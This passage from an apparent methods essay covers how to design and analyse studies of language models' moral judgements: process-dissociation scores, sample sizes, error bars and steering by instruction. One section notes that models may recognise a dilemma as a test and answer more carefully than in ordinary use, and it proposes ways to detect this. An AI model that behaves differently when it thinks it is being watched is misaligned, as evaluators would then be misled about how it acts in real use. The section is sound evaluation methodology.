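number of scenarios = 7.85 × V / 0.1²

V is the variance, across scenarios, of the difference between the two models' C scores. Suppose each model's C has a standard deviation of 0.3 between scenarios. This is realistic because the standard deviation would be 0.28 if consequences changed a perfectly consistent model's answer one time in five, independently under each norm. If the two models' scores also have a correlation of 0.5, V is 0.09 + 0.09 − 0.09 = 0.09, and the study needs 71 scenarios.

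That assumes the researcher knows each rate of acting exactly. With a limited number of runs, chance increases the variance of each model's C by at most 0.25 divided by the number of runs. The table uses this maximum.

| Runs per version | Scenarios needed | Requests per language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 464 | 1,856 |
| 12 | 104 | 4,992 |
| 100 | 75 | 30,000 |

Twelve runs of about 100 scenarios are a reasonable compromise, because more runs would barely reduce the number of scenarios researchers need to write. With only 12 scenarios, a study could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.24, even with unlimited runs, and that is larger than most human groups' C. These figures depend on the assumed standard deviation, so researchers should estimate it in a pilot study. Qiu found that coding results from a few earlier systems predicted the precision of a typical new system's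 score quite well.

Researchers also need a suitable method for calculating error bars. If a model accepts none of 12 forbidden actions, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends a Bayesian interval, which here runs from about 0 to 25 percent. For the averages of C and N, researchers can estimate the error by repeatedly drawing whole scenarios at random and recalculating the scores, which keeps all the answers to a scenario together. This works poorly with few scenarios, and *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of at least 50 independent groups for a related method.

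Comparing many models creates false positives. Ten models make 45 pairs, so about two would differ significantly by chance even if all ten were the same. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can correct for this.

### Choosing the analysis

Besides the CNI model and the CAN algorithm, a researcher could use a logistic regression with an interaction term:

log-odds of acting = a + b × consequences + c × norm + d × consequences × norm + scenario effect

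The interaction d shows whether consequences have a different effect when the norm requires action. It measures something similar to the CNI model's test of fit, but on a different scale, and the two can give conflicting results. The table shows two imaginary language models discussed earlier.

| | Forbidden, beneficial | Forbidden, costly | Required, beneficial | Required, costly | CNI model | Interaction |
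|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language model | 36% | 16% | 76% | 56% | Fits | −0.17 |
| Second language model | 27% | 5% | 73% | 27% | Doesn't fit | 0 |

Consequences change the first model's percentages by the same amount under both norms, but change its log-odds by different amounts. The reverse is true for the second model. Neither scale is the correct one, so researchers who claim that norms and consequences interact should always say which scale they used.

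The CAN scores are the best choice for the main result because they can be calculated even when a model never varies its answers. In that case, the CNI parameters can be undefined and the regression coefficients can become infinite. The regression is more useful for estimating how answers change with the number of lives and the wording, but it doesn't solve the problem that perfect answers to congruent cases cause for the other two methods. The CNI model is still needed for comparisons with published human scores.

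### Testing the scores with instructions

If the scores measure what they should, telling a model how to decide should change them in predictable ways. The table gives the CAN scores expected of a model that reads every scenario as intended and obeys perfectly.

| Instruction | C | N | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow moral rules whatever the outcome | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Choose the better outcome whatever the rules | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
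| Never intervene | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Real models won't reach these values, but the first instruction should raise N and the second should raise C. If a score doesn't change, the answers to the separate questions about norms and outcomes can help explain why. If the model identifies the norm correctly but doesn't follow it when told to, it has ignored the instruction. If it misidentifies the norm, the scenario may be at fault. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers, and only 13 tested whether instructions can steer a model's moral judgements.

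The study also needs a control instruction of the same length, since any added text might change the answers. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) included a version of its rules matched in length to a longer instruction about virtue. In *Principled Under Pressure*, asking two models to think about what was at stake moved their choices towards their own moral judgements more than a non-moral task of the same length did. For one of them, OLMo-3, naming the norm was enough to produce about a third of the effect. An instruction that names the norm in a scenario could therefore raise N without showing that the model can find the norm on its own, so the instruction should be general.

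### Recognition of the test

A model may recognise a sacrificial dilemma as a test and answer more carefully than it would in ordinary use, as the newer Claude models may have done in the hacking exercises. If recognising the test makes a model equally reluctant to act in all four versions, it will mostly lower A. If it makes the model stricter about rules, N will be too high.

A researcher could show each prompt to the model in a separate request and ask whether it looks like a test. They could then present the same decision as ordinary work, such as a hospital director's request for a memo recommending what to do, and compare the scores. Comparing runs where the model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't would be weaker evidence, because whether the model mentions a test may depend on the answer it was already likely to give.

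### Tidy scenarios or realistic ones?

Snoswell and colleagues object that the moral tests in all but one of the 69 papers they surveyed use "pre-packaged" scenarios, in which the researchers have already picked out the morally relevant facts. A person giving advice, or a model working on its own, first has to notice those facts. They also object that researchers pay too much attention to verdicts and too little to the reasoning behind them.

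Kilov and colleagues' second experiment supports the first objection, but the differences were modest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst at identifying relevant features in the new scenarios, and their estimate implies that people would still prefer its response to the human one about 41 percent of the time. The researchers also chose the best of several human responses for the comparison. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

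Tidy scenarios have advantages that process dissociation needs. Kilov and colleagues grant that such scenarios are useful for standardisation. If a model has to find the number of lives at stake in a long document, a low C may mean that it missed the number or that it gave the number little weight. A tidy scenario removes the first possibility. Researchers can also more easily change one fact at a time and compare the model with people who read the same story.

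Researchers can write each scenario twice, once as a short story and once as a set of emails or records that contains the same facts among irrelevant ones. Suppose a model has a C of 0.4 in the short version and 0.1 in the long one. If it can correctly report the number of lives at stake when asked about the long version, it found that fact but gave it less weight when choosing. If it can't, C is lower because the model overlooked the fact.
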